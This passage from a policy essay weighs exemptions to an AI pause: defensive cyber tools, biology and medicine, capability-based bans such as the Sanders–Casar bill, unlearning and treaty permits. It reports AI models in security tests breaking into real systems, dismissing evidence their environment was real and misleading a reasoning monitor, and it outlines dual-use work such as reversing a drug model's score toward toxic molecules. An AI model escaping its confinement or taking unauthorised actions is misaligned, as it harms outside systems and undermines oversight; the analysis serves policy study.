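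The contest systems combined existing language models with software the teams wrote themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits to use their models. An inspector who had watched those models being trained would not have seen the teams' software, because the model developers didn't write it. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, and four were available on the day of the results. Attackers can now download the software as easily as defenders can.

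Karnofsky's separation between calculating and executing is therefore reversible, since a user can add back the instruction to execute that a developer leaves out. A pause could still forbid training that rewards a model for completing long tasks unaided, since such training makes the model a better agent. An inspector could look for it in the developer's records. The ban would not affect models that already have the skill, including open-weight ones.

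The rest of the enforcement has to happen where people use the model, and Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid such intrusive policing. A company that runs a closed model can see when a customer's program sends thousands of requests without a pause, a check that is missing with open-weight models. Even then, the company may not know whether a person is approving the resulting actions.

A hospital that wants to obey the law is easier to inspect, because it can keep a log of every approval. But the log only records that a technician clicked "yes", not whether the technician read the repair. Branwen expects people to check less as they come to trust a system, and describes signs that operators of American military drones were becoming rubber stamps under work pressure. An inspector could add a few deliberately bad repairs to the queue and see whether the technician rejects them.

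### When the test environment is open

Requiring approval only for the final repair assumes that the earlier steps happen in a closed test environment. The flaw-finder has to attack a copy of the hospital's software to prove that a flaw is real, and it may try thousands of attacks without human approval. This is safe only if the flaw-finder cannot reach real systems, or leaves them alone when it can reach them.

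In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

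Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further study it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and they kept working on the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. This eases concerns about deception, but not about confinement, because the models did the damage while trying to do what the testers had asked.

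Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, as Anthropic says, but it would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave a model internet access and it took actions they had not authorised. A defender may also need to give a model internet access, for example to check whether outsiders can get into a hospital's network.

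The models ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But a flaw-finder's job is to attack software, so its work is closer to the tests than to ordinary use. Newer models do better but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict real-world behaviour.

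An exemption for autonomous defensive tools would therefore need conditions on where they run and what they can reach, because a system built for a good purpose can still leave its test environment. It would also need a person or a monitor to check actions that affect the outside world. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A technician could make the same mistake, so the approval screen should show which machine the agent is about to contact and not just the agent's explanation.

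## Exempting AI by field of application

An exemption by field is the easiest kind to explain. A parliament could pause AI but exempt medicine and driving, and nobody would have to measure how general or autonomous a system is. Even one of the best-known advocates of a total halt has considered a version of this exemption.

### One exception for biology

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that AI could kill everyone, declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He added that if he could write the law however he liked, he might make one exception, for systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train these systems on internet text,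 or to the level where they "start talking or planning". He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban even slightly.

Each condition removes something an AI would probably need to escape human control. Training only on biology excludes programming, which a system could use to copy or improve itself. Leaving out internet text removes most of what people have written about computers and about each other, so the model has little knowledge it could use to deceive anyone. The limit on talking and planning is a safeguard in case general abilities appear anyway.

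The exception offers much less protection against weapons. Yudkowsky's article describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and uses the resulting proteins to build artificial life. Such an AI would need a goal, a plan and the information that laboratories take orders by email. A model trained only on proteins has none of these, but a malicious person using it to make a weapon could supply all three.

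Yudkowsky is interested in biology partly because he hopes it could make people smarter, giving them a better chance of solving the problem themselves. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that carefully targeted biotechnology AI might speed up this work, though it calls the plan very uncertain.

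Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes how such an exception might work within a single international project, with all other frontier development banned. A weak AI would rewrite the facts from medical papers in a special-purpose language, and the project would then train a second AI on those facts alone. Ordinary papers are unsuitable for this training because they mention the wider world and reveal a good deal about how their authors think.

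MIRI regards everything an AI has to learn as a safety burden, some subjects much more than others. It guesses that programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine does. But an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually have to reason about the world behind the medical facts, and so become more generally intelligent. A project to build such an AI would have to stop at the first warning sign, and MIRI says Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, already showed signs of that kind routinely. The project might find cures for cancer before it had to stop, but MIRI would still prefer not to try, because it would trust at most about ten people to run the project and does not think governments should take MIRI's word for who they are.

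An inspector could check before a training run starts that the data contains no human language. Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, would pass, while the scientific language model Galactica would fail. A model trained without human language will not learn to use it. Planning is harder to check, because it is not obvious how anyone would notice that a model trained on DNA had learned to plan.

Most exemptions by field are looser than Yudkowsky's. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the costs of caution* gives the usual reasoning: if the danger comes from systems like large language models, and medicine, robotics and self-driving cars use other kinds of AI, then caution about language models need not delay those fields. But these kinds of AI now overlap more. *A case study of the application of AI* tested ChatGPT on three drug-discovery tasks. Without special training for them, ChatGPT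 proposed plausible molecules that did well in computer predictions. A clause that simply exempts "medical AI" could therefore cover a new frontier chatbot.

### A drug-design model with its goal reversed

An experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, suggests that even a model that meets all of Yudkowsky's conditions can be dangerous if someone misuses it. The company uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to discuss how others might misuse such AI. Ekins runs the company and had worked in the field for decades, but writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the team had never considered this.

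The company's program proposes new molecules and uses a score to guide its search. Normally a molecule gains points if the program predicts it will act on the disease and loses points if the program predicts it will be toxic. In an experiment published in 2022, Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors changed the score to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, which surprised the team because the training data had not contained them. Others were new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

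These results were all predictions, as the team did not make or test any of the molecules. It also withheld details of the method and decided not to narrow down the list. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear unreasonable and said the world already has enough chemical weapons.

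These are good reasons not to count all 40,000 molecules as weapons. But the experiment is relevant to exemptions even if none of them would work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a program built for medicine.

The program would probably have qualified for Yudkowsky's exception. It worked on a biomedical problem, learned from molecules instead of internet text, and could neither talk nor plan. A compute limit would not have restricted the experiment either. Scientific American reported that the team used a 2015 Mac. Assuming a generous ten trillion operations per second, the computer would have performed about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations in six hours. That is roughly a fifty-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP threshold below which Scher and colleagues leave training unrestricted.

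A field label describes how developers intend to use a model but does not change what the model can do. A drug company needs a model that can recognise toxic molecules, because otherwise the model might propose drugs that poison patients. If an exemption for medicine does not allow that ability, drug design loses a safety feature.

Broader labels have the same problem. The experiment was scientific research, and the EU's AI Act excludes models used exclusively for that purpose, according to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025).

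### What a thief would gain

Attack and defence overlap much more in some fields than in others. Bengio and colleagues define the offence-defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and warn that developing defensive AI can shift it in either direction. A rough way to judge a field is to ask what a criminal would gain by stealing a copy of the system.

| Field | What defenders get | What a thief gets | Overlap |
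|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A car that drives itself | A car that drives itself | Small |
| Disease surveillance | Early warning of an outbreak | Little from case counts, more from predictions about new strains | Depends on the task |
| Screening of DNA orders | A warning about a suspicious order | A way to rehearse getting past the check | Small if the screener stays private |
| Vaccine design | Candidate vaccines and antibodies | Knowledge of how a virus interacts with the body | Large |
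| Vulnerability research | A list of flaws to repair | A list of flaws to attack | Almost complete |

A task favours defence when its output is useful mainly to whoever controls what is being protected. For example, a warning from a hospital's network alarm helps a technician who can disconnect a computer but is of little use to an intruder. A DNA screener similarly helps a manufacturer who can refuse an order. Attackers could use a copy of either system to practise avoiding detection, so developers should not publish them.

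Screening also has to keep up with models that design biological sequences. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, describe research in which AI-designed sequences got past screening software. Developers patched the software, and the redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests. A pause on developing both design models and screening software would leave screening exposed to existing design models, so there is a good case for exempting screening updates.

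An exemption for disease surveillance should distinguish between tools by their potential for misuse. A program that notices an unusual number of fevers in one city has little offensive use. Pannu and colleagues, however, count some models that predict a pathogen's spread from its genes as dual-use. Hanke and colleagues give the example of EVEScape, a model built specifically to predict which viral mutations can evade the immune system, which could help both health agencies and attackers.

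Vaccine design overlaps more with harmful research. Hanke and colleagues note that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone strengthen a virus's attachment to the cells it infects. Defenders also have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine before it protects anyone. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. An attacker still needs laboratory skill, which a design model does not provide.

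Driving is almost the reverse of biology, because a driving model would give an attacker little beyond what a human driver can already do, but driving well requires broad knowledge of the world, as Aguirre observed. A car company could therefore argue that it needs a very general model, which would weaken a pause meant to prevent loss of control. Under Yudkowsky's exception, a driving model would be forbidden, while a protein model is fairly safe with respect to loss of control, although someone who stole the protein model could probably do more harm with it.

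### The flaw-finder again

Vulnerability research is the worst case in the table because attackers and defenders use the same abilities, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out. In mid-2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable was offline, the Trump administration said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed a "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI, replied in *AI #173* that such a fix was impossible, because a model skilled enough to write secure code also has the skills to attack it.

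The remaining question is who gains more when attackers and defenders both have such a tool. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces this question to a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who examined the effects of both sides investing more in computer security. A calculation shows why the answer can change as the tool improves. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them. If the hospital installs a share *u* of the available repairs, attackers will know of 100 × *p* × (1 − *pu*) flaws that are still open.

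| Share of flaws each side finds | Open flaws known to attackers if the hospital installs every repair | If it installs half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

A moderately good tool makes things worse for both hospitals. An excellent one protects the hospital that installs every repair but harms the other even more. A hospital would have to install more than about 71% of the repairs to benefit from the improvement from 50% to 90%. If attackers and defenders used the same tool, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders who started first. But a hospital that rarely updates its software would gain little from the head start.

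Some direct evidence is more favourable to defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in contests where each had to attack and defend at once. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, the difference between successful defences and successful break-ins was not statistically significant. Multi-stage attacks often did not finish within the 15-minute limit. Real attackers do not face that limit, however, and a hospital may take weeks to install an update.

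Leaving vulnerability research out of the exemption is also risky. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that if attackers get AI tools for this research anyway and defenders have no equivalent, defenders become steadily more exposed, which it calls an "offensive overhang". A blanket exemption for computer security would therefore be a mistake, and so would a blanket ban.

### Narrowing a field by task, data and output

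Supporters of exemptions by field can reply that a law need not exempt all of medicine. It could name particular tasks, restrict the training data and limit what a finished model may produce. This is a good reply, especially for biology.

Hanke and colleagues point out that developers build many biological models for one purpose known before training starts, whereas worrying abilities in general-purpose AI tend to emerge unintentionally. They propose reviewing a model before training if it will probably have a dangerous capability or will learn from sensitive data. Most biological models pose no substantial risk and would need no review, so cancer research could mostly continue. Broad models such as Evo 2 would be harder to review because they have no single purpose. EVEScape would need a review because of its declared task, even if its developers only wanted better vaccines, and reviewers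 would then have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

Data is easier to check than intent. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control over newly created biological data. The lowest level covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how variants of pandemic-capable viruses become more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. Approved researchers could work on sensitive data inside a secure system without removing it.

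Some evidence suggests that this would work. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 and Evo 2 performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left out viral data. But further training on viruses that infect humans improved Evo 2's predictions, including those about which coronavirus variants can evade immunity. A pause would therefore have to control later training as well as the original data, particularly if the developer had published the model's weights. These data levels also would not have stopped the drug-design experiment, which used public data on molecules, not pathogens.

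Limits on output are weaker still once a model leaves its developer's computers. The developers of *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 drug-design system, acknowledge that the same method could generate toxic compounds. They filter out molecules that the system predicts are toxic, but they also plan to release the trained model. The filter depends on predicting toxicity, the same ability that Urbina and Ekins used to design toxic molecules. Ekins has suggested offering such tools only through an online interface, where the company can control how people use them. This would protect the filter, but hospitals and universities would depend on the company for access.

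All of these limits would need frequent revision. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their levels would have to change if models could learn dangerous properties from less sensitive data, and several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and spread. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, because defenders would need to share it quickly, but nobody could recall the data afterwards. Pannu and colleagues note that lists of named pathogens give clear rules but cannot adapt to new technology, and they want regulators to update risk thresholds regularly as test results come in.

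Governments may not update exemptions quickly enough. A 2024 US policy recommended that institutions voluntarily review computational models that could directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens. In May 2025 an executive order called for the policy to be revised or replaced, but Hanke and colleagues reported about a year later that no new version had appeared. A pause would need a rule for what happens when an exemption's revision is late. If the old exemption stayed in force, it could admit models that its drafters had not foreseen. If it lapsed, a vaccine laboratory might have to stop work until officials issued a new one.

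## Exempting AI by what it is able to do

A law can ban AI that has certain dangerous abilities and allow all other AI, whatever its purpose or field. Scher and colleagues wanted such a rule in their treaty but dropped it because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training. Sanders and Casar still included one in their bill.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, contains two bans and a pause. The first ban is permanent and covers superintelligence. In the outline that Sanders and Casar published in early September 2026, superintelligence included AI that matched people across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, someone could have argued that models already on sale were superintelligent. The text Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September has a stricter definition. According to Stan's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence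 and create a Department of AI* (2026), it covers a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The second ban covers warning signs. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and internal use counts as deployment. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The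 sixth may be resisting shutdown, which the sponsors' outline names as a dangerous capability.

The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It applies to "advanced" AI, which Stan reports the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was above that limit. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 were trained with less than a quarter as many operations, so the pause would allow somewhat larger successors.

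The outline mentions no exemption for research, defence or narrow systems, so what stays lawful seems to depend on the limits themselves. Hospital tools will easily fall short of superintelligence, and most will stay below 10²⁵ operations. The six traits are more of a problem, because they apply to models of any size and will still apply after the pause ends. The outline sets penalties of up to twenty years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

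### Hospital tools under the list

The table applies the five traits known from press coverage to the network alarm and the flaw-finder from the hospital case, and to a narrow model that designs vaccines.

| Trait | Network alarm | Vaccine-design model | Flaw-finder built on a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly speeds up AI research | No | No | Probably, since its base model writes code |
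| Hacks into computers | No | No | Yes |
| Gives uplift in designing weapons | No | Possibly | Possibly, through its base model |
| Deceives humans | Only if it runs decoys | No | Possibly, through its base model |
| Modifies its own functions | Possibly, if it retrains itself | No | Possibly, if it can edit its own code |

The flaw-finder fails because it proves that a flaw is real by breaking into a copy of the hospital's software. The sponsors' outline uses the term "unauthorized" cyberattacks, which might protect an honest security company, but authorisation depends on the user. Attacking the hospital's server is a crime unless the hospital has signed a contract allowing it. The model needs the same skill in either case, so a pure list of abilities can't take the contract into account.

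Whether the vaccine model is exempt depends on what counts as uplift, the added ability a system gives someone attempting a task. Suppose a model raises a trained virologist's chance of completing a design task from 50% to 55%, and a student's from 1% to 2%. The virologist gains more in percentage points, but the student's chance doubles. If both could have got the same help from a free program already online, the new model arguably adds nothing. A statute would have to specify a comparison and a threshold. If it didn't, a careful lawyer would probably tell a vaccine company to stop, given the prison sentences.

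The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is also ambiguous. A court could treat it as a condition that every listed trait has to meet. A model that knows only about proteins will not lead to superintelligence, however good it gets, so the vaccine model would then be lawful, but so would a drug-design program that someone has adapted to design poisons. If the listed traits count automatically, the bill forbids the poison designer and may forbid the vaccine model too.

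The alarm is nearly an easy case, but a good one may keep retraining itself because normal traffic on a hospital network changes from month to month, and somebody could describe that as modifying its own functions. Hospitals can also set up decoys, such as a fake patient database that no honest employee has reason to open. An AI that makes the decoy convincing deceives humans on purpose, yet few people would want to ban it. Drafters could fix both problems with a few words. For example, they could limit the bans to deceiving the system's own operators and to changes those operators have not approved, but no similar fix is available for hacking.

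Because one trait is enough, errors in testing add up. Suppose the new department tests every system for all six traits, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of harmless systems will fail at least one test. More lenient tests would flag fewer harmless systems but miss more dangerous ones.

### Whether the bill outlaws today's AI

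Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and was enthusiastic about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. Reason argues that the bill would still outlaw the models that frontier laboratories have today. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list.

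Reason accepts that people could argue about whether current models "greatly" accelerate research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling is "great" is a matter of opinion, but Reason points out that the bill has no such qualifier for "automate".

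Casar and Reason can both be right. A program that reads X-rays or forecasts the weather has none of the traits, so the bill would not stop all AI. It would stop the strongest general models, which defenders of computer networks have come to rely on. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alone would be enough for the bill to stop it.

The bill is stricter than the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues because it bans possession, while the treaty lets people keep using existing models. Under the bill, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers might have to delete it if the model turns out to be good at breaking into systems, even though criminals attacking the hospital would keep their copies. An American law also can't reach copies abroad, though the bill would require the government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence.

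The disagreement over medicine is partly about which AI will produce the breakthroughs. When the sponsors announced the bill, before its text was public, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, that the worst risks remain speculative, and that safety research and security work should continue alongside development. Casar seems to expect cures from the AI that the bill leaves alone. Some biological models fall below the compute limit, so a good deal of medical research could probably continue, though the weapons trait might restrict work on dangerous viruses. General models also help with drug discovery, which supports ITIF's argument about medicine. Its claim that the worst risks are speculative is less convincing after the summer's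 break-ins, at least for computer security.

Some people who worry about superintelligence also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the subject seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but gave it little chance in a Republican Congress.

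### A ban on self-improvement alone

In November 2026 Casar proposed a much smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Casar told a podcast that the bill would be an important priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republican support.

A narrow bill of this kind would spare the network alarm and the vaccine model, since neither has anything to do with building AI. Its effect on the flaw-finder depends on whether it bans the ability to speed up AI research or the activity itself. A ban on the ability would cover the flaw-finder's base model and most other strong coding models, because a model that writes good software can usually write the software for training another model. If the bill banned only the activity, everyone could keep their coding models as long as they didn't use them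 to develop stronger AI, so defenders would lose none of their current tools.

Casar has not settled how the ban would define "recursive self-improvement." Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term once and does not define it, according to Reason. The bill's closest thing to a definition is its first precursor trait, which describes an ability. Copying that trait into the skinny bill would remove much of the idea's appeal.

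An activity ban needs inspectors inside the laboratories, but only at the few companies that train frontier models. The inspectors would have to distinguish ordinary help, such as a chatbot finding a mistake in an engineer's training program, from automation, such as a thousand agents choosing, running and interpreting experiments overnight. A law could draw the line by requiring people to do a certain share of the work. If people must do a quarter of it at their usual speed, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most four times faster. Inspectors could check job records for experiments that no person chose, although, as with the technician approving repairs, a record of approval does not prove that anyone thought about the experiment.

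The ban would still slow the arrival of new defensive models, and using AI to help keep AI under control might itself count as banned AI research. The ban would also do nothing about a model that helps someone design a weapon or attack a hospital, as long as that model did not build a better AI model. Its purpose is to prevent loss of control of AI, and it seems better suited to that than the list of six.

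### ControlAI's plan and the British bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had proposed a shorter list two years earlier. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. It would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment it runs in, and "unbounded" AI, whose developers cannot show in advance what it will and will not do. It also includes licensing, and limits on how generally capable a system may be.

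These bans concern loss of control, so they would probably allow a narrow vaccine model but might not allow the flaw-finder. The environment that confines a model is software and has flaws of its own, so a model that can break into a hospital's server may well be able to escape. Much would depend on how strong the environment is, and a developer could keep a model lawful by building a stronger environment. That is a useful incentive, but it means the same model could be legal in one data centre and illegal in another.

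ControlAI also drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament shortly before the American one appeared. Under the definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would curb AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. It also provides for monitoring and curbs on the precursors to such systems, with fines or prison for offenders. Sobel told parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine, but that superintelligence is different because it would not be a tool. The bill is very unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill without government support.

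The British definition exempts medical AI more clearly than the American list does, because an alarm or a vaccine model does not render the authorities ineffective. The flaw-finder probably doesn't either, unless someone could use it to shut down police or army networks. But an official would find it hard to tell whether a new model meets the definition, because the clearest proof would be that the model had already rendered the authorities ineffective.

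*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes a related criticism of proposals that ban whatever might lead to human extinction. Because regulation has to act before the harm, it recommends banning concrete precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties do. It also warns that courts can tolerate vague definitions of ordinary crimes only because a mistake there does not end civilisation. By this standard, the restrictions on precursors are the most important part of the British bill. The American list takes the right approach but is badly worded, because "uplift" and "greatly accelerate", unlike uranium enrichment, have no agreed unit of measurement.

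The post predicts that a ban on AGI would rely on civil fines after the event, which companies could avoid by meeting the letter of the rule. Sanders and Casar at least address that worry with prison sentences. But severe penalties make it more important that people can tell what is illegal. A company unsure whether its model "deceives humans" may give up a harmless product to be safe.

### Removing the dangerous ability

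A model with a dangerous ability may not need to be banned if its developer can remove that ability. Under the outline by Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise such removals, and only superintelligence would be destroyed. Defenders hope that a model can lose its harmful skills without losing its protective ones.

The clearest attempt comes from biology. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. As a result, the model did little better than guessing at how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. It remained good at other work, such as judging mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1.

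This works as a safety measure, but vaccine designers also need the missing knowledge. The developers separated human viruses from the rest of biology, which does not separate attack from defence. A cancer researcher loses almost nothing, but a health agency that wants to know whether a new strain will escape existing vaccines gets no help from the model.

Further training can also bring back some of what the developers left out. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that after further training on human viruses, Evo 2 scored about 0.6 at recognising coronavirus variants that evade immunity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The added data did not include that coronavirus. This ability is too weak to build much on, but the result suggests that leaving out data delays a determined user of an open-weight model more than it stops them.

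Results for language models are more encouraging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering held up far better than earlier safeguards that developers add at the end of training.

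How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or thirteen minutes on sixteen H100 chips at full speed. An intelligence service could use thousands of times as much computing, although it might struggle to find that much more relevant text. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack both the information and the skill to look for it.

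Removing knowledge from a finished model works less well than filtering its training data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested several methods meant to make a model forget. Retraining the models on some of the forgotten facts brought accuracy on other forgotten facts back to 88% of its original level, so the knowledge had evidently still been in the weights. This is a problem for a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose, because the models that already have dangerous abilities are finished, and filtering their training data would mean training them again from scratch.

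Computer security is even harder, because there is no separate body of data to leave out of training. Mythos Preview, for instance, became good at exploiting flaws as a by-product of general progress. A developer could remove descriptions of past attacks, but a model that understands software well would work out many of them anyway. A model that understood software too poorly to be dangerous would be useless for repairing it. Companies can train a model to refuse requests for attacks, or release it in two versions with different safeguards, but the ability stays in the weights and anyone who steals them can use it.

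### Testing a model that already exists

The American bill forbids anyone to *develop* a system with a listed trait, but a developer can usually find out whether a system has one only by building it. A company might spend months training a model in good faith, then test it and find that it is illegal. If the company suspected a problem and avoided testing, a prosecutor could call that reckless, so it has a reason to test. But it also has a reason to test less thoroughly, because it could lose the model if the results are strong.

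Testing during training would help. A developer that ran the tests after every tenth of the planned computation and stopped at the first warning sign would usually catch a growing ability before the model was at its most dangerous. This works only if the ability grows steadily enough for the tests to detect it early. It also misses abilities that come from what people add later, such as the software that let ordinary language models find flaws autonomously in DARPA's contest.

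Officials could also forecast a model's abilities from earlier or smaller models, but this can fail. An official who had approved Mythos Preview because the older Opus 4.6 was much better at repair than at attack would have been badly wrong.

The bill avoids some of this difficulty by also limiting computation. During the pause, nobody may train a model with 10²⁵ operations or more, so there is no need to predict what such a model could do. Afterwards, according to Roll Call, companies would submit plans to the department before development and would need its approval before releasing anything to the public. Officials reading those plans would know the size of the training run, the data and the stated purpose, about as much as the inspector knew in the hospital case. Their review before release would come too late to prevent the model from being stolen from the laboratory.

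Smaller models wouldn't face even the first check. Stan describes a charter that companies would need after the pause for their advanced AI, meaning AI above the compute limit. A company could train a model to find software flaws with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 used, about a third of that limit, without sending anyone a plan. The model might be illegal from the day it learned to break into a server, and the department would probably hear of it from the company's testers or the first victim.

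## Exempting AI by permit and by approved user

A permit system does not need a perfect definition of safe AI, because officials decide on one project at a time. They can look at the training data, the developer and the security of the building, and set conditions based on what they find. But whether a project is exempted then depends on who the officials are and which government they answer to.

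The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the most detailed permit system of these proposals. A developer can get a permit for a mid-sized training run and, in special cases, for one so large that the treaty would otherwise forbid it.

### From report to approval

Article IV of the draft sets out the procedure, including the review of code and data and the two inspectors' signatures described earlier. The developer's government files the report with an estimate of the compute. The staff of the treaty's technical body can ask for more documents and can refuse the run if they do not see enough of the data. They also approve small changes in advance, so engineers can fix problems during a long run without applying again.

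The American and Chinese inspectors compare the code with a list of permitted techniques, and either side can demand changes instead of refusing outright. Once training begins, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and later for the finished model. If it finds worrying abilities, it can stop that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe to continue. These checks partly make up for the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities from a plan.

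The list covers methods that shape a model's weights, such as its architecture, training algorithm and data preparation, but not methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues want the list partly to detect forbidden research, since an unfamiliar method suggests that somebody has been working on better algorithms. Above the monitoring threshold, developers may use only listed methods, so they can't use even a harmless new method until it is listed.

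The technical body can also grant carveouts for things such as medical technology, self-driving cars and tests of AI safety, and for anything else "deemed safe" by its director. Either the United States or China can veto a carveout. A carveout can create a presumption of approval for a mid-sized training run, or allow a run above the ban threshold to go ahead under the technical body's oversight.

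The clause names neither cyber defence nor biodefence. Some biodefence work might still qualify, since a vaccine is arguably medical technology. The flaw-finding program from the hospital case would have to qualify as an activity "deemed safe", and few directors would want to sign a statement that a program that breaks into software is safe.

### Research on narrow AI

Article VIII restricts research as well as training, but only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Restricted subjects include better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered, unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. A research division decides which of this work may continue under monitoring and which must stop.

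The same article permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Researchers can ask the division how it would classify a project, which should help small laboratories that want an answer before spending money.

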